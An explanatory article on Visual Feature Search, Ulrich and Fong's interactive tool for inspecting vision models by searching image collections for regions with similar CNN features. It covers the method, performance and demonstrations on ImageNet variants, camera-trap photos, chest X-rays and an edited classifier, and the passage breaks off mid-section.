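# Interactive Visual Feature Search: Devon Ulrich and Ruth Fong's tool for inspecting vision models

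## What the tool does and where it came from

Visual Feature Search (VFS) is an open-source tool for inspecting computer vision models, AI systems that learn from example pictures to classify or interpret new ones. A user marks part of one picture, and the tool searches a collection of other pictures for the parts that a chosen model represents most similarly to the marked part. Devon Ulrich and Ruth Fong built VFS at Princeton University, where Ulrich was an undergraduate and Fong taught computer science, and first described it in November 2022.

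The user runs a search in a notebook page in the web browser, for example by opening a photograph of a unicycle and painting over the wheel with the mouse. The tool then shows a row of other photographs, best match first, each with the matching region marked and a score beside it. The user can search again by painting over another region, such as the saddle or the pavement. In an example from the supplementary material to *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (2024), the matches for a unicycle wheel are other unicycle wheels, with scores above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. The same search on a different unicycle photograph, from a set that image classifiers tend to get wrong, returned unrelated things with scores below 0.8.

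In *Interactive Visual Feature Search*, Ulrich and Fong phrase the question behind such a search as "what does the model consider to be most similar to this image region?" "Consider" is shorthand for a numerical comparison. The model turns every picture into numbers, and two regions count as similar when their numbers are close. The numbers depend on which part of the model they are taken from.

### Layers, feature maps and nearest neighbours

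A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes this grid in a series of steps called layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters, which are blocks of numbers set during training, across the whole picture. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the picture fits the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. The next layer applies its own filters to these sums, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and the layer after that can respond to combinations of those combinations. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fong (2020) cites experiments by Been Kim and colleagues to support a common view that early layers tend to respond to simple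 properties such as colour, and late layers to whole objects.

A layer's output for one picture is called a feature map. Like the picture, it is a grid, but it is usually much coarser and has a much longer list of numbers at each position. Many VFS demonstrations use ResNet50, a standard CNN, and read the feature map at conv5, its last group of convolutional layers. According to the supplement to the 2024 paper, this map is a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 512 numbers at each, which makes 49 lists and 25,088 numbers per picture. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, each position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, though its numbers also depend on much of the surrounding picture.

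Training produced the 512 numbers because they helped with the model's task, and none of them is labelled "spoke" or "rubber". One way to interpret them is to take the list at the position over the unicycle's wheel and search the feature maps of thousands of other pictures for the lists most like it. These nearest neighbours come from real photographs, so a person can look at the photographs and see what they have in common. VFS can search for a region that covers one position or several. It measures likeness by cosine similarity, a score for how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude.

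Because the tool ranks whatever is in the collection, a search for a unicycle wheel in a collection without wheels still returns a full row of results. Only low scores, or a user who notices the mismatch, would reveal the problem. The results therefore depend on both the collection and the layer the user chooses.

### Why Ulrich and Fong wanted another visualisation tool

Researchers already had many ways to picture what a vision model does. The best known is the attribution heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the model's output. Grad-CAM is a widely used method for making these heatmaps, and Fong's early research produced two more. Another family of methods, feature visualisation, shows what kind of picture most strongly activates a single unit inside the model. Ulrich and Fong object that these are mostly static figures that carry limited information. In the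 unicycle example, a bright patch over the wheel shows that the wheel mattered, but not whether the model's features represent it as a wheel, as any round outline or as a bundle of thin lines. A row of nearest neighbours helps to distinguish these possibilities, and if the first row is ambiguous, the user can mark a smaller piece and search again.

*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) still describes most explanations of vision models as static and often hard for users to interpret. It adds that no single fixed explanation can suit people with different levels of expertise.

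Interactive tools also existed. OpenAI Microscope is a website for browsing pictures of what activates the units of a fixed list of well-known models. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 interactive article by Chris Olah and colleagues, combined several kinds of visualisation to let readers click on part of an image and see what the model had detected there. Ulrich and Fong grant that such tools explain CNN behaviour well. But they argue that few people use them in day-to-day research because the tools generally cover only a handful of models selected by their makers, and a researcher with a new model has to do considerable work before seeing anything. The claim about low use is plausible, but the paper offers no usage figures to support it.

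Fong's thesis had sorted the same tools more finely. It separates tools that researchers can reuse from those that cannot readily move to a new model, such as DrawNet, which displays the connections inside one particular CNN. Fong counts *Building Blocks* as reusable but warns that a user must first convert the model to the format of a software library called Lucid and compute a set of feature visualisations. For some of the tools that the 2024 paper criticises, then, the obstacle was the effort of setting up, not a hard limit to certain models. The case for VFS is therefore practical and depends on how soon it gives a researcher with an unfamiliar model a first useful picture.

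Ulrich and Fong name four lighter tools that are easy to attach to a new model, including one of Fong's own, but only some of them show what happens inside the model. Teachable Machine and the What-If Tool, both from Google, work with a model's inputs and outputs. TensorBoard, a monitoring tool that comes with TensorFlow, does show internal values, but mainly as plots of their distribution.

### The forerunner: Interactive Similarity Overlays

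Fong developed Interactive Similarity Overlays with Alexander Mordvintsev, Andrea Vedaldi and Chris Olah. It forms a chapter of the 2020 thesis, and the four presented it on 25 October 2021 at a workshop on visualisation for AI at the IEEE VIS conference. The user sees several pictures side by side and moves the mouse over one of them. The patch under the pointer becomes the reference, and every other patch on the screen brightens or darkens according to how similar the model's numbers for it are to those for the reference. Fong compares the tool to a stethoscope, which a doctor can move around the body in search of something odd.

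The thesis describes three uses of the tool. A user can view the same picture at several layers to see how the representation changes with depth. With several photographs of golden retrievers, the user can check whether selecting the patch over one dog's head highlights the heads of the others. The user can also rotate or rescale a picture step by step to see which features persist.

VFS keeps the overlays' central idea of letting the user compare regions interactively by cosine similarity. The overlays compare fixed square patches, one grid position at a time, across about ten pictures. In VFS, the user draws a region of any shape, and the search typically covers about 50,000 pictures, the size of the validation set of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in this field. On a 7 by 7 grid, going from ten pictures to 50,000 increases the number of positions to compare from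 490 to 2.45 million.

Searching 50,000 images can also turn up similarities that nobody thought to look for. Someone who picks ten images has already guessed which ones might be similar, and uses the overlays to check. But the larger search shows only the top results, while the overlays show every comparison, including dissimilar patches. The user therefore cannot tell from the pictures alone whether the fifth match narrowly beat ten thousand others.

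Fong's thesis ends its discussion of the overlays by listing possible extensions, including self-supervised models (models that learn without human labels) and medical images. Ulrich and Fong later applied VFS to both.

### The same method as image retrieval, for another purpose

Princeton University's web page for Fong's research group describes VFS as a reverse image search for regions that uses a model's intermediate activations, the numbers in its feature maps. Image retrieval researchers have long ranked pictures by the cosine similarity of their CNN features, and Ulrich and Fong say in the 2024 version that their search method resembles those commonly used in that field. They say the novelty is an easy-to-use Python library for interpreting models of the user's choice.

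Ulrich and Fong still draw two distinctions between VFS and image retrieval. The first is about the goal, and it holds up well. A retrieval system uses a CNN to find pictures that look alike to a person. If a search for a bell pepper returns something else, the system has failed and its engineers will look for better features. In VFS, the same result is a finding about the model. The 2024 supplement shows searches from three pictures of bell peppers, and only the one from the kind of photograph the model was trained on led to other bell peppers. The wrong neighbours are useful to someone who wants to know why a classifier has trouble with the other two. Switching to a stronger model is the natural way to improve retrieval, but it would defeat the purpose of VFS.

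Their second distinction is interactivity, which lets users try several ideas in quick succession. This seems weaker than the first, since many image search services also let people crop a picture and search again. But VFS also lets interpretability researchers control what they want to vary, above all the model and the layer.

### Three versions of the paper

Ulrich posted the first version as a preprint in November 2022, in the final year of a Princeton degree. The preprint describes VFS as a tool for any CNN, with a Python library and several notebooks. It reports tests on ordinary classifiers trained on labelled pictures, self-supervised models, and a classifier that other researchers had edited by hand to correct a mistake. The abstract also mentions an efficient search that uses cached features so the tool can handle large collections.

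A shorter account followed in December 2023 at "XAI in Action", a workshop on explainable AI at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The abstract of *Interactive Visual Feature Search* in the workshop's listing emphasizes new applications in medical imaging and wildlife classification. Ulrich had by then graduated with a senior thesis on the fairness of vision models for medical imaging, which may be where the interest in X-rays came from. The abstract also includes a plan to open-source the tool, although the 2022 abstract had already linked to the code. The wording may be left over from a version submitted without the authors' names. Princeton University's page lists the workshop paper as peer-reviewed but non-archival, meaning that reviewers had assessed it but it did not appear in formal proceedings, so the authors could still publish the work elsewhere.

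They did so in June 2024, at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR. Ulrich had moved to the trading firm Jane Street, but according to a footnote, the work dates from Ulrich's time at Princeton. This version includes the full X-ray and wildlife cases, along with experiments on an edited classifier and on self-supervised models. The speed measurements are new to this version. A search through the conv5 features of 50,000 images took 0.26 seconds on average, on a graphics processor available through Google's online notebook service.

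In the 2024 version, Ulrich and Fong also make a broader claim about which models the tool suits. In the two earlier abstracts they wrote that it works with any CNN. In this one they write "most modern vision models", and in the text they name vision transformers, a newer type that cuts a picture into patches and relates each patch to all the others. The tool only needs some layer of the model to produce a grid with a list of numbers at each position. Many transformers can meet this condition, so the claim is reasonable, but every model in the paper's experiments is a CNN.

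In the 2024 paper, Ulrich and Fong present a range of cases but do little to measure whether the impressions from a search are correct, which limits how much their examples can show. The closest they come is a set of plots in the X-ray case, which show how the similarity scores are distributed across the whole collection. They acknowledge this gap at the end of the paper, calling the tool qualitative and advising users to pair it with quantitative analysis.

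## Setting up and running a search

To run a search, a VFS user chooses a model, one of its layers, a search dataset and a query region. Changing the model, layer or dataset requires preparing a new set of features, which can take many minutes. Drawing a new query region takes seconds, so users do most of their exploring by changing the region.

### The model and the layer

Ulrich and Fong's tool requires only that a model have a layer that outputs a feature map, a grid with C numbers at each position. Most CNN classifiers have such layers up to the point where they average the grid into one list of numbers for the whole picture, which leaves no positions to search. The library works best with PyTorch, a common framework for building neural networks, but it can also handle models and datasets from other frameworks.

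A vision transformer's output has to be arranged into a grid before a search. The model outputs a row of lists of numbers, one for each patch of the picture, often with an extra list that represents the whole picture. The user would drop any extra list and arrange the rest to match the positions of the patches. A 224-pixel picture cut into 16-pixel patches would give a 14-by-14 grid. The 2024 demonstrations don't include a search with a vision transformer. They use only ResNet50, VGG16 and DenseNet-121.

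The choice of layer affects how much memory a search needs as well as the kind of similarity it finds. In the 2022 preprint, Ulrich and Fong save memory by reading the second-to-last convolution of a block instead of the block's final output. In the last group of ResNet50 blocks, each block's final convolution expands the list at each position from 512 numbers to 2,048, so reading the earlier convolution cuts storage to a quarter. However, a ResNet block also adds a copy of its input, carried by a shortcut, to its result. The 512 numbers come from before that addition, so they leave out whatever the shortcut carries to the rest of the model.

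### The search dataset and the query region

The search dataset needs no labels, because the tool compares only features, though labels help people interpret the results. The dataset also does not have to include the model's training images. Ulrich and Fong use the ImageNet validation set for most demonstrations. For wildlife camera photographs, they also show a second ranking limited to one result per camera location, so that near-identical frames from the same camera do not fill the row.

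The user marks the query region by painting on the picture with a brush. The region can have any shape, including a ring or two separate spots. Ulrich and Fong adapted the highlighting widget from GANPaint, a 2019 program by David Bau and colleagues for editing photographs by painting on them.

The tool then scales the painted shape down to the grid of the feature map to produce the mask, which has a weight from 0 to 1 at each position. At conv5, where each position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, painting half of a square would give that position a weight of about 0.5. Finally, the tool trims the outer rows and columns in which every weight is zero, leaving a small rectangle. Unpainted positions inside the rectangle keep a weight of zero, so they don't affect the search.

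### From a region to a score

Let F be the feature map of the query image, G the feature map of one image in the search dataset, and m the trimmed mask. Count positions in F from the corner of the trimmed rectangle. The tool multiplies each list in the query region by the mask weight at its position and strings the results together into one long list, the query vector q:

q(i, j, k) = m(i, j) × F(i, j, k)

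Here i and j give the position and k runs through the C numbers stored there. The tool then lays the same mask over the other image, shifted by a rows and b columns, and builds a candidate vector r in the same way:

r(i, j, k) = m(i, j) × G(i + a, j + b, k)

The score of this candidate is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

cosine = (q · r) / (‖q‖ × ‖r‖)

The dot product q · r is the sum of the products of matching entries. The length ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of q, and ‖r‖ is calculated the same way from r. After scoring every candidate in every image, the tool sorts them and displays the highest-scoring ones.

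The number of candidates depends on the size of the mask. A 3 by 2 mask fits on a 7 by 7 grid in 5 × 6 = 30 places, which makes 1.5 million candidates in 50,000 images. A mask of one position fits in 49 places per image. A mask that covers the whole grid fits in only one, so the search compares entire images.

Programmers have long used the same formula on raw pixels, in a technique called template matching. *Object Detection*, a page in the manual of the widely used image-processing library OpenCV, includes a version with a mask that matches the VFS score term for term. Template matching on pixels finds patches with nearly the same colours in the same arrangement, while VFS compares the model's features, so it can match two wheels of different colours if their features are close.

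### One convolution in place of a sliding window

Ulrich and Fong score the 30 candidates in each picture by using the query region as the filter of a convolution. Like a CNN layer, the convolution slides the filter over a grid and adds up products, which graphics processors (GPUs) can do for many positions and pictures in parallel. This gives the same scores as cutting out, masking and scoring each candidate in turn, but faster.

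The filter has to include the mask twice. One application removes everything outside the query region from the query. The candidate needs masking too, but masking each candidate separately would bring back the slow loop. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, the tool can move the candidate's weights into the filter:

q · r = sum of (m × F) × (m × G) = sum of (m² × F) × G

The filter m² × F stays the same for the whole search, and the feature maps of the search dataset can go in unmasked. Ulrich and Fong mention "a similar convolution" for the lengths of the candidates without writing it out, but the formula follows from the definition of r:

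‖r‖² = sum of m² × G²

The tool can square the features of each picture and slide the squared mask over them. The length of q is the same for every candidate, so the tool calculates it only once per search.

Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues used this shortcut before VFS, in *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking* (2016), to follow an object through a video. In each later frame, they searched only an area around the object's previous position. They compared the object's features from the first frame with every window of that area in one operation, which they noted is mathematically equivalent to scoring each window separately. Andrea Vedaldi, one of the five authors, later worked with Fong on the similarity overlays. The tracker's network was trained to produce features for this comparison, whereas VFS uses whatever features the model under study already has.

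### A worked example

For example, a mask might cover two positions, with weights 1 and 0.5, in a layer with two numbers per position. The query image has the features (1, 2) and (2, 0) at those positions. The candidate has (2, 4) and (0, 2).

The direct route masks both sides first:

- q = (1, 2, 1, 0), with length √(1 + 4 + 1 + 0) = √6
- r = (2, 4, 0, 1), with length √(4 + 16 + 0 + 1) = √21
- q · r = 2 + 8 + 0 + 0 = 10

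The cosine is 10 / (√6 × √21) = 10/√126, or about 0.89.

The convolution method leaves the candidate unmasked and puts both masks into the filter. The squared weights are 1 and 0.25, so the filter is (1, 2, 0.5, 0). Multiplying it by the raw candidate features (2, 4, 0, 2) gives 2 + 8 + 0 + 0 = 10 again. The candidate's squared features add up to 20 at one position and 4 at the other, so its squared length after masking is 1 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 = 21, and the score is the same as before.

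In this example, a filter masked only once would also give 10, because the features at the half-weighted position have a dot product of zero. If the candidate had (2, 2) there instead of (0, 2), the correct product would be 11, but a filter masked only once would give 12.

A candidate can score near 0.9 even when part of the region doesn't match at all, because positions with large feature values and high mask weights dominate the sum. In the example, the candidate's features point in exactly the same direction as the query's at one position and share nothing with them at the other, yet the total is 0.89.

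### Stored features, memory and speed

Most of the work in a search is computing the feature maps of the search dataset, which are the same whatever region the user paints. VFS therefore computes them once and saves them in a compressed file, the cache. For each new query, the tool only has to run one picture through the model and compare its features with the stored ones. Users can also share the cache, so a colleague can repeat a search without processing the dataset again.

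The size of the cache depends on the shape of the feature map. At conv5 of ResNet50, each picture takes 7 × 7 × 512 numbers of 4 bytes, or about 100 kilobytes, so 100,000 pictures take 10.04 billion bytes. Ulrich and Fong report this as 9.35 GB, where a gigabyte is 2³⁰ bytes.

Features from earlier layers take more storage because their grids are finer. In ResNet50, the corresponding map one group before conv5 has 14 by 14 positions with 256 numbers each, which doubles the storage. The group before that doubles it again, so its features for 50,000 pictures would take nearly 19 GB, more than the 16 GB of memory on the GPU used in the 2024 tests. A user who wants to compare several layers needs to store a separate set of features for each.

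According to the 2022 preprint, computing the features took 20 minutes. A search took 31 seconds when the features were read from disk and 3 seconds when they were already in memory. For the 2024 version, Ulrich and Fong timed searches more systematically on an NVIDIA T4 GPU. They drew 20 query regions by hand and averaged the search times over ImageNet subsets of four sizes.

| Images | Cache size | Search time, features in GPU memory | Search time, features in ordinary memory |
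|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2.34 GB | 0.139 s | 0.820 s |
| 50,000 | 4.67 GB | 0.263 s | 1.668 s |
| 75,000 | 7.01 GB | 0.420 s | 2.542 s |
| 100,000 | 9.35 GB | 0.564 s | 3.435 s |

Search time grows roughly in proportion to the number of images, as expected for a tool that checks every candidate. Searches take about six times as long when the features are stored in ordinary memory, which Ulrich and Fong attribute mainly to moving the features to the GPU in batches. They did not rerun the 2022 code for the 2024 paper, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 3 seconds to 0.26 seconds comes from better software and how much from where the features were stored.

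Ulrich and Fong expect VFS to be most useful for datasets of around 100,000 images or fewer. For the ImageNet training set, which has about 1.28 million images, the conv5 features would take up about 120 GB. The tool could still search them in batches. At the rate in the table, a search would take about 44 seconds if the features fit in ordinary memory, and longer from disk, which would make it hard to try one region after another.

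### Limits of size, position and context

The tool shifts the mask but never resizes, rotates or mirrors it. If a wheel covers three by three positions in the query and only one in another photograph, no candidate lines up with the smaller wheel part for part. The search may still find the smaller wheel, but only because the model's deep features often stay similar when an object's size changes somewhat. A failed match is harder to interpret, because the model may represent the two wheels differently, or it may represent their parts similarly but in an arrangement that doesn't fit the mask. Marking a single position avoids the arrangement problem but limits the query to a smaller piece of the image.

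Bertinetto and colleagues handled differences in size by running each search at five slightly different scales. VFS could do the same by storing features for several sizes of each picture, but five sizes would require a cache roughly five times as large.

The grid also limits how small a region a user can select. At conv5, someone who paints over a single spoke of a unicycle wheel may touch only one grid cell. That cell gets a small weight, but because it is the only one selected, the weight scales both vectors equally and cancels out of the cosine. Painting a tenth of the cell therefore gives the same search as painting all of it. An earlier layer has a finer grid, but its features respond to different things.

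Shifting the mask also relies on an object producing the same features wherever it appears in the picture, which is only approximately true. At conv5, moving the mask by one position corresponds to 32 pixels, so an object that has moved by 16 pixels is divided differently among the squares. Features near the border also differ, because most CNNs add blank values, called padding, around the picture. Bertinetto and colleagues left padding out of their tracker for this reason, but VFS can't remove it because it works with the model as given.

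The features under the mask can also contain information from outside the highlighted region, because VFS applies the mask to the feature map after the model has processed the whole picture. In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) calculated how much of the input can influence one position in the final feature map. For VGG16, this area is a square 212 pixels wide, almost the full width of a 224-pixel picture. For the version of ResNet50 that they examined, it is 483 pixels wide, so a position in the middle can depend on every pixel in the picture.

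These figures are upper bounds, and the pixels within the square do not count equally. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) contains a proof that in many cases a pixel's influence follows a bell curve around the centre, so the area that matters in practice is only a fraction of the theoretical one. The highlighted square is thus a fair guide to where most of the information comes from. But if a search from a unicycle wheel returns other wheels, the rider above the wheel may have influenced the results, and the display does not show this.

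### What the score leaves out

Cosine similarity ignores the overall strength of the features. In the worked example, a candidate with (2, 4) and (4, 0) would score exactly 1, although each of its numbers is twice the query's. In many layers, larger numbers mean a pattern is more clearly present, so a faint trace of a wheel can score as high as a sharp one. Ignoring strength can be useful, such as when two photographs differ in contrast. It becomes a problem if the model's decision depends on strength, because the search then scores two regions as identical even though the model's later layers process them differently.

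The scores also depend on how training scaled each of the C numbers. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models of the kind used to recommend films. They proved that, for one common way of training these models, rescaling the individual features changes the cosine similarities without changing any predictions, and can make the similarities meaningless. They expect similar or larger problems in deep models, where training may scale each layer differently.

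Rescaling a feature could change the ranking in a search. Suppose the query has the features (1, 2) at a single position, and two candidates have (2, 1) and (0, 1). Their scores are 0.80 and 0.89, so the second candidate ranks higher. If the model multiplies the first number by ten in every picture and the next layer divides it by ten, the model's predictions stay the same, but the scores become 0.99 and 0.20, so the first candidate ranks higher.

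Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from the training, not the measure. If features are held to length one during training, they can no longer be rescaled freely, and cosine similarity gives the same ranking as ordinary distance. Bouhsine grants that the warning still applies to deep networks whose layers each have their own implicit scaling, and to features normalised only after training. A typical VFS search fits both descriptions. Some self-supervised models train with normalised features, but usually only at their final output, and VFS reads an earlier layer.

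The rankings still have some value, because a trained model has one fixed scaling, every candidate in a search shares it, and cosine similarity has worked well for image retrieval in practice. Ulrich and Fong do not test how much a different scaling would change their results, so the size of the problem for VFS is unknown.

Comparing scores between layers or models is riskier, because the scaling and the typical score for unrelated regions both differ. For example, a layer with no negative outputs can't produce a score below 0, while other layers can go down to −1. Language models have the same problem. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) compares their layers with a normalised score, which is the average similarity of the real pairs minus that of randomly shuffled pairs, divided by the largest possible difference.

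A VFS user could first score a sample of random regions to get a baseline for each layer. If random regions average 0.8 in one layer, a match of 0.9 is halfway from that average to 1. If they average 0.2 in another, a match of 0.7 is about 63% of the way to 1, so it is more distinctive despite its lower raw score.

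## Using the tool to debug a classifier and look for spurious features

A classifier can give the right label for the wrong reason. If nearly every snowmobile in the training photographs stands on snow, the model may rely on the snow, and it may then mislabel a car on a snowy road. Snow would be a spurious feature: something that tends to appear with a label in the training images but is not part of what the label means. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, viewed tens of thousands of images that had fooled classifiers and noticed that the models associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

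Four of the demonstrations in Ulrich and Fong's 2024 paper deal with classifiers and their mistakes. Some of the four can show much more than others about why a classifier made a prediction.

### Mosques, unicycles and bell peppers

The first demonstration tests how a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet represents images unlike its training photographs. For each of three subjects, Ulrich and Fong used a photograph from the ImageNet test set, a photograph from ImageNet-A, and a drawing from ImageNet-Sketch. They highlighted part of the subject and searched the conv5 features of the ImageNet validation set.

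| Highlighted subject | ImageNet photograph | ImageNet-A photograph | ImageNet-Sketch drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosque | Mosques | Similar textures, not mosques | Similar textures, not mosques |
| Unicycle wheel | Unicycle wheels | Unrelated things | Unicycle wheels |
| Bell pepper | Bell peppers | No bell peppers | No bell peppers |

The ImageNet photographs of peppers and mosques scored clearly higher than those from ImageNet-A, as with the unicycle photographs. The drawings scored lower too, below 0.8 for the unicycle and the pepper.

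The ImageNet-A failures are not very surprising, because Hendrycks and colleagues built the collection from ResNet50's mistakes. They downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, ran two ResNet50 classifiers on them, and deleted every picture that the classifiers got right or for which either gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after filtering, and the researchers picked 80 of those by hand. People can still recognise about 90% of the final images. The ResNet50 in the VFS demonstration may not be one of the two used for filtering, but the images are hard for other models too. DenseNet-121, a different CNN, gets only about 2% of ImageNet-A right.

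A failed search on an ImageNet-A mosque therefore can't show how often ResNet50 fails on mosques. But the wrong neighbours suggest that the trouble is already present at conv5, which the filter could not show because it used only the final label. A label can be wrong even when the features are sound, if the last step of the model combines them badly. Ulrich and Fong attribute the trouble to the unusual scale and texture of the mosques, which is plausible, but they did not vary either one. Scale is especially hard to judge with this tool because the search never resizes the mask.

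The drawings are a fairer test, because nobody selected them for fooling a model. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) describes ImageNet-Sketch as 50,000 black-and-white images, 50 for each ImageNet class, collected to test models outside their usual domain. For two of the three drawings, the search didn't return the same kind of object. It may have worked for the unicycle wheel because a wheel is mostly lines, while a drawn pepper loses its colour and shine. The wheel's matches still scored below 0.8, as did the unrelated matches from ImageNet-A, so a low score doesn't by itself mean that a match is wrong.

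The ordinary photographs used as queries came from the same collection process as the search dataset. Their features may therefore be close, and their scores high, because the photographs are of the same general kind as well as because they show the same object. Hendrycks and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, to measure how far apart the collections are. The distance from the ImageNet validation set was about 1 for the ImageNet test set and about 50 for ImageNet-A.

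### Animals at different camera locations

The second demonstration uses iWildCam, a collection of photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The model comes from Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), whose *WILDS* benchmarks test models under conditions that differ from those in training. Their version of iWildCam has 203,029 images from 323 cameras. They trained a ResNet50 on images from 243 of the cameras to recognise 182 classes, including "empty", and kept the other cameras for validation and testing.

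Ulrich and Fong highlighted animals and searched the iWildCam images for similar conv5 features. These searches returned close matches from other locations, with scores of around 0.9. For a deer at night, the top three results came from three different cameras. When they highlighted a patch of background instead, only images from the same camera scored above 0.7. They conclude that the model's animal features carry over between locations, and that this supports Koh and colleagues' finding that the model generalises "fairly well".

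Koh and colleagues' own results are less encouraging. Their main measure, macro F1, fell by about a third, from 47.0 at familiar cameras to 31.0 at new ones. Macro F1 combines the share of the model's identifications of a species that are right with the share of that species' animals it finds, and gives every species equal weight. Plain accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, but common animals and empty frames dominate that figure. Koh and colleagues prefer macro F1 because rare species are often the ones ecologists most need to monitor.

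The search results do not necessarily contradict the benchmark. A search shows only the best few matches among thousands of candidates, and a model that usually fails on a rare species can still produce close matches for a deer. Matches from another camera may also come from one the model saw in training, since most of the cameras supplied training images. Ulrich and Fong do not say which of the matching cameras did.

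The background result also has a second possible explanation. A fixed camera photographs the same trees every day, so we should expect close matches within one location. But a model that learned a rule such as "this clearing usually means impala" would also need features that distinguish locations. Koh and colleagues think the model probably does overfit to particular species at particular places. The search shows that conv5 contains information about location, but not whether the classifier uses it.

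One query in the 2024 supplement did involve a known mistake, a daytime photograph of a cow that the model labels as a horse. The best match from the same camera scored 0.96. The best matches from other cameras were horses, with scores of 0.94 and 0.93. This cow's conv5 features are therefore close to those of horses photographed elsewhere, and a classifier using those features could easily confuse them.

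This is a useful lead for someone debugging the model, but a margin of 0.02 or 0.03 is weak evidence that the cow's features depend on its location. Camera traps take pictures in short bursts, so the match at 0.96 could be the same cow a few seconds later. The horses might also have come first because there were few other cows to match. Cows make up about 2% of the dataset, or roughly 4,000 images, and if most of them come from a few cameras, there may be few daytime cows elsewhere. A user could check this by looking up the highest-scoring cow from any other camera. A score of 0.92 would mean the model hardly separates cows from horses, while a score of 0.6 would mean the features have a more serious problem with cows in new places.

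### An enlarged heart

The X-ray demonstration goes further than the others by comparing scores across a whole dataset. Ulrich and Fong used a DenseNet-121 that someone else had trained to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, and searched the features from its last feature layer. The search dataset was ChestXray-14, from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. It contains 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, according to *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018).

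The query was an X-ray that the model had correctly diagnosed as showing cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. *Using Radiomics as Prior Knowledge for Thorax Disease Classification and Localization* (2020) explains that the usual criterion is a heart that takes up more than half the width of the chest. When Ulrich and Fong highlighted the heart, the nearest neighbours were hearts of other patients with cardiomegaly. When they highlighted the right lung in the same X-ray, the neighbours came from patients with mixed diagnoses.

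Ulrich and Fong admit that the two rows of pictures differ only slightly. The box plots beside them, which show where the middle half of a set of values lies, are stronger evidence. For the heart query, X-rays with cardiomegaly tended to have higher scores than those without it. For the lung query, the two distributions were nearly identical.

The lung is a good control because it comes from the same X-ray, so anything that affects the whole image should affect both queries. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can use the contrast and sharpness of a chest X-ray as a shortcut to a diagnosis of COVID-19. Users can't highlight contrast as a region, but if X-rays with cardiomegaly had shared a distinctive contrast, and the features had captured it, the lung query would probably have separated the two groups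 too. It did not, which is modest evidence against that kind of shortcut, based on one patient's X-ray.

Ulrich and Fong introduce the demonstration as a way to understand why a model made a decision. They conclude, more cautiously, that the prediction of cardiomegaly is "correlated specifically with the heart region of the X-ray". Even this goes a little beyond the box plots, which group the X-rays by whether the patient has cardiomegaly, not by what the model predicted. The plots show that the model's features for an enlarged heart resemble its features for other enlarged hearts. Any model whose features capture the size and shape of a heart could produce the same plots, including one trained to diagnose something else.

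### Similar features and causes of a prediction

A typical CNN classifier turns features into a diagnosis by averaging each of the C numbers over the grid, multiplying each average by a weight specific to the disease, and adding up the results. VFS doesn't use these weights, so its search scores can't show which features, or which region, led to the diagnosis. For example, swapping the weights for cardiomegaly with those for pneumonia would change the model's diagnoses but leave every search score the same.

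A position can closely match the query and still add nothing to the classifier's total for a diagnosis. Suppose the layer has two features per position, with weights of 0 and 3 for cardiomegaly, so only the second feature counts towards the diagnosis. The highlighted position, which is the query, has the features (4, 1), and two candidates have (4, 0) and (1, 1). Their cosine similarities to the query are 0.97 and 0.86, so the tool ranks the first candidate higher. But the first candidate adds nothing to the total for cardiomegaly, while the query and the second candidate each add 3. The first candidate resembles the query only in the feature with zero weight.

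Class activation mapping does use the weights. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced it for networks that end in the averaging step described above. If F(i, j, k) is the k-th number at position (i, j), and w(k) is the weight of that number for a given class, then the map has this value at each position:

M(i, j) = sum over k of w(k) × F(i, j, k)

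The map's values add up to the model's score for that class, apart from constants, so each value is that position's contribution to the score. In the small example, the map would be 3 at the highlighted position and 0 at the first candidate.

*CheXNet* (2017) includes such maps of chest X-rays for pneumonia and other diseases. Grad-CAM replaces w(k) with a measure of how strongly the class score responds to small changes in each feature, so it also works on models without the averaging step. Researchers still use it on the type of network in the VFS demonstration, for example in *CBAM-Enhanced DenseNet121 for Multi-Class Chest X-Ray Classification with Grad-CAM Explainability* (2026).

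A bright patch over the heart in a class activation map could reflect a wide heart or a pacemaker, an ambiguity common to heatmaps. Nearest neighbours would help distinguish the two. Using both methods on the cardiomegaly patient would have given stronger evidence than either alone, but the 2024 paper includes no class activation map, although the trained weights were available.

### Vehicles on snow

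In the fourth demonstration, Ulrich and Fong examined a VGG16 classifier, trained on ImageNet, before and after it was corrected. The original model often mistook vehicles on snow for snowmobiles or snowplows. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, corrected it by changing the weights of a single layer.

Their method relies on how a layer turns the input numbers at each position into output numbers. They marked the road in an ImageNet photograph of a police van and made a copy with snow texture covering the road. They recorded the layer's input where the copy had snow and its output where the original had road. Then they adjusted the weights, in as limited a way as possible, so that the snow input would produce the road output. The method needs no class labels, and one artificial example was enough.

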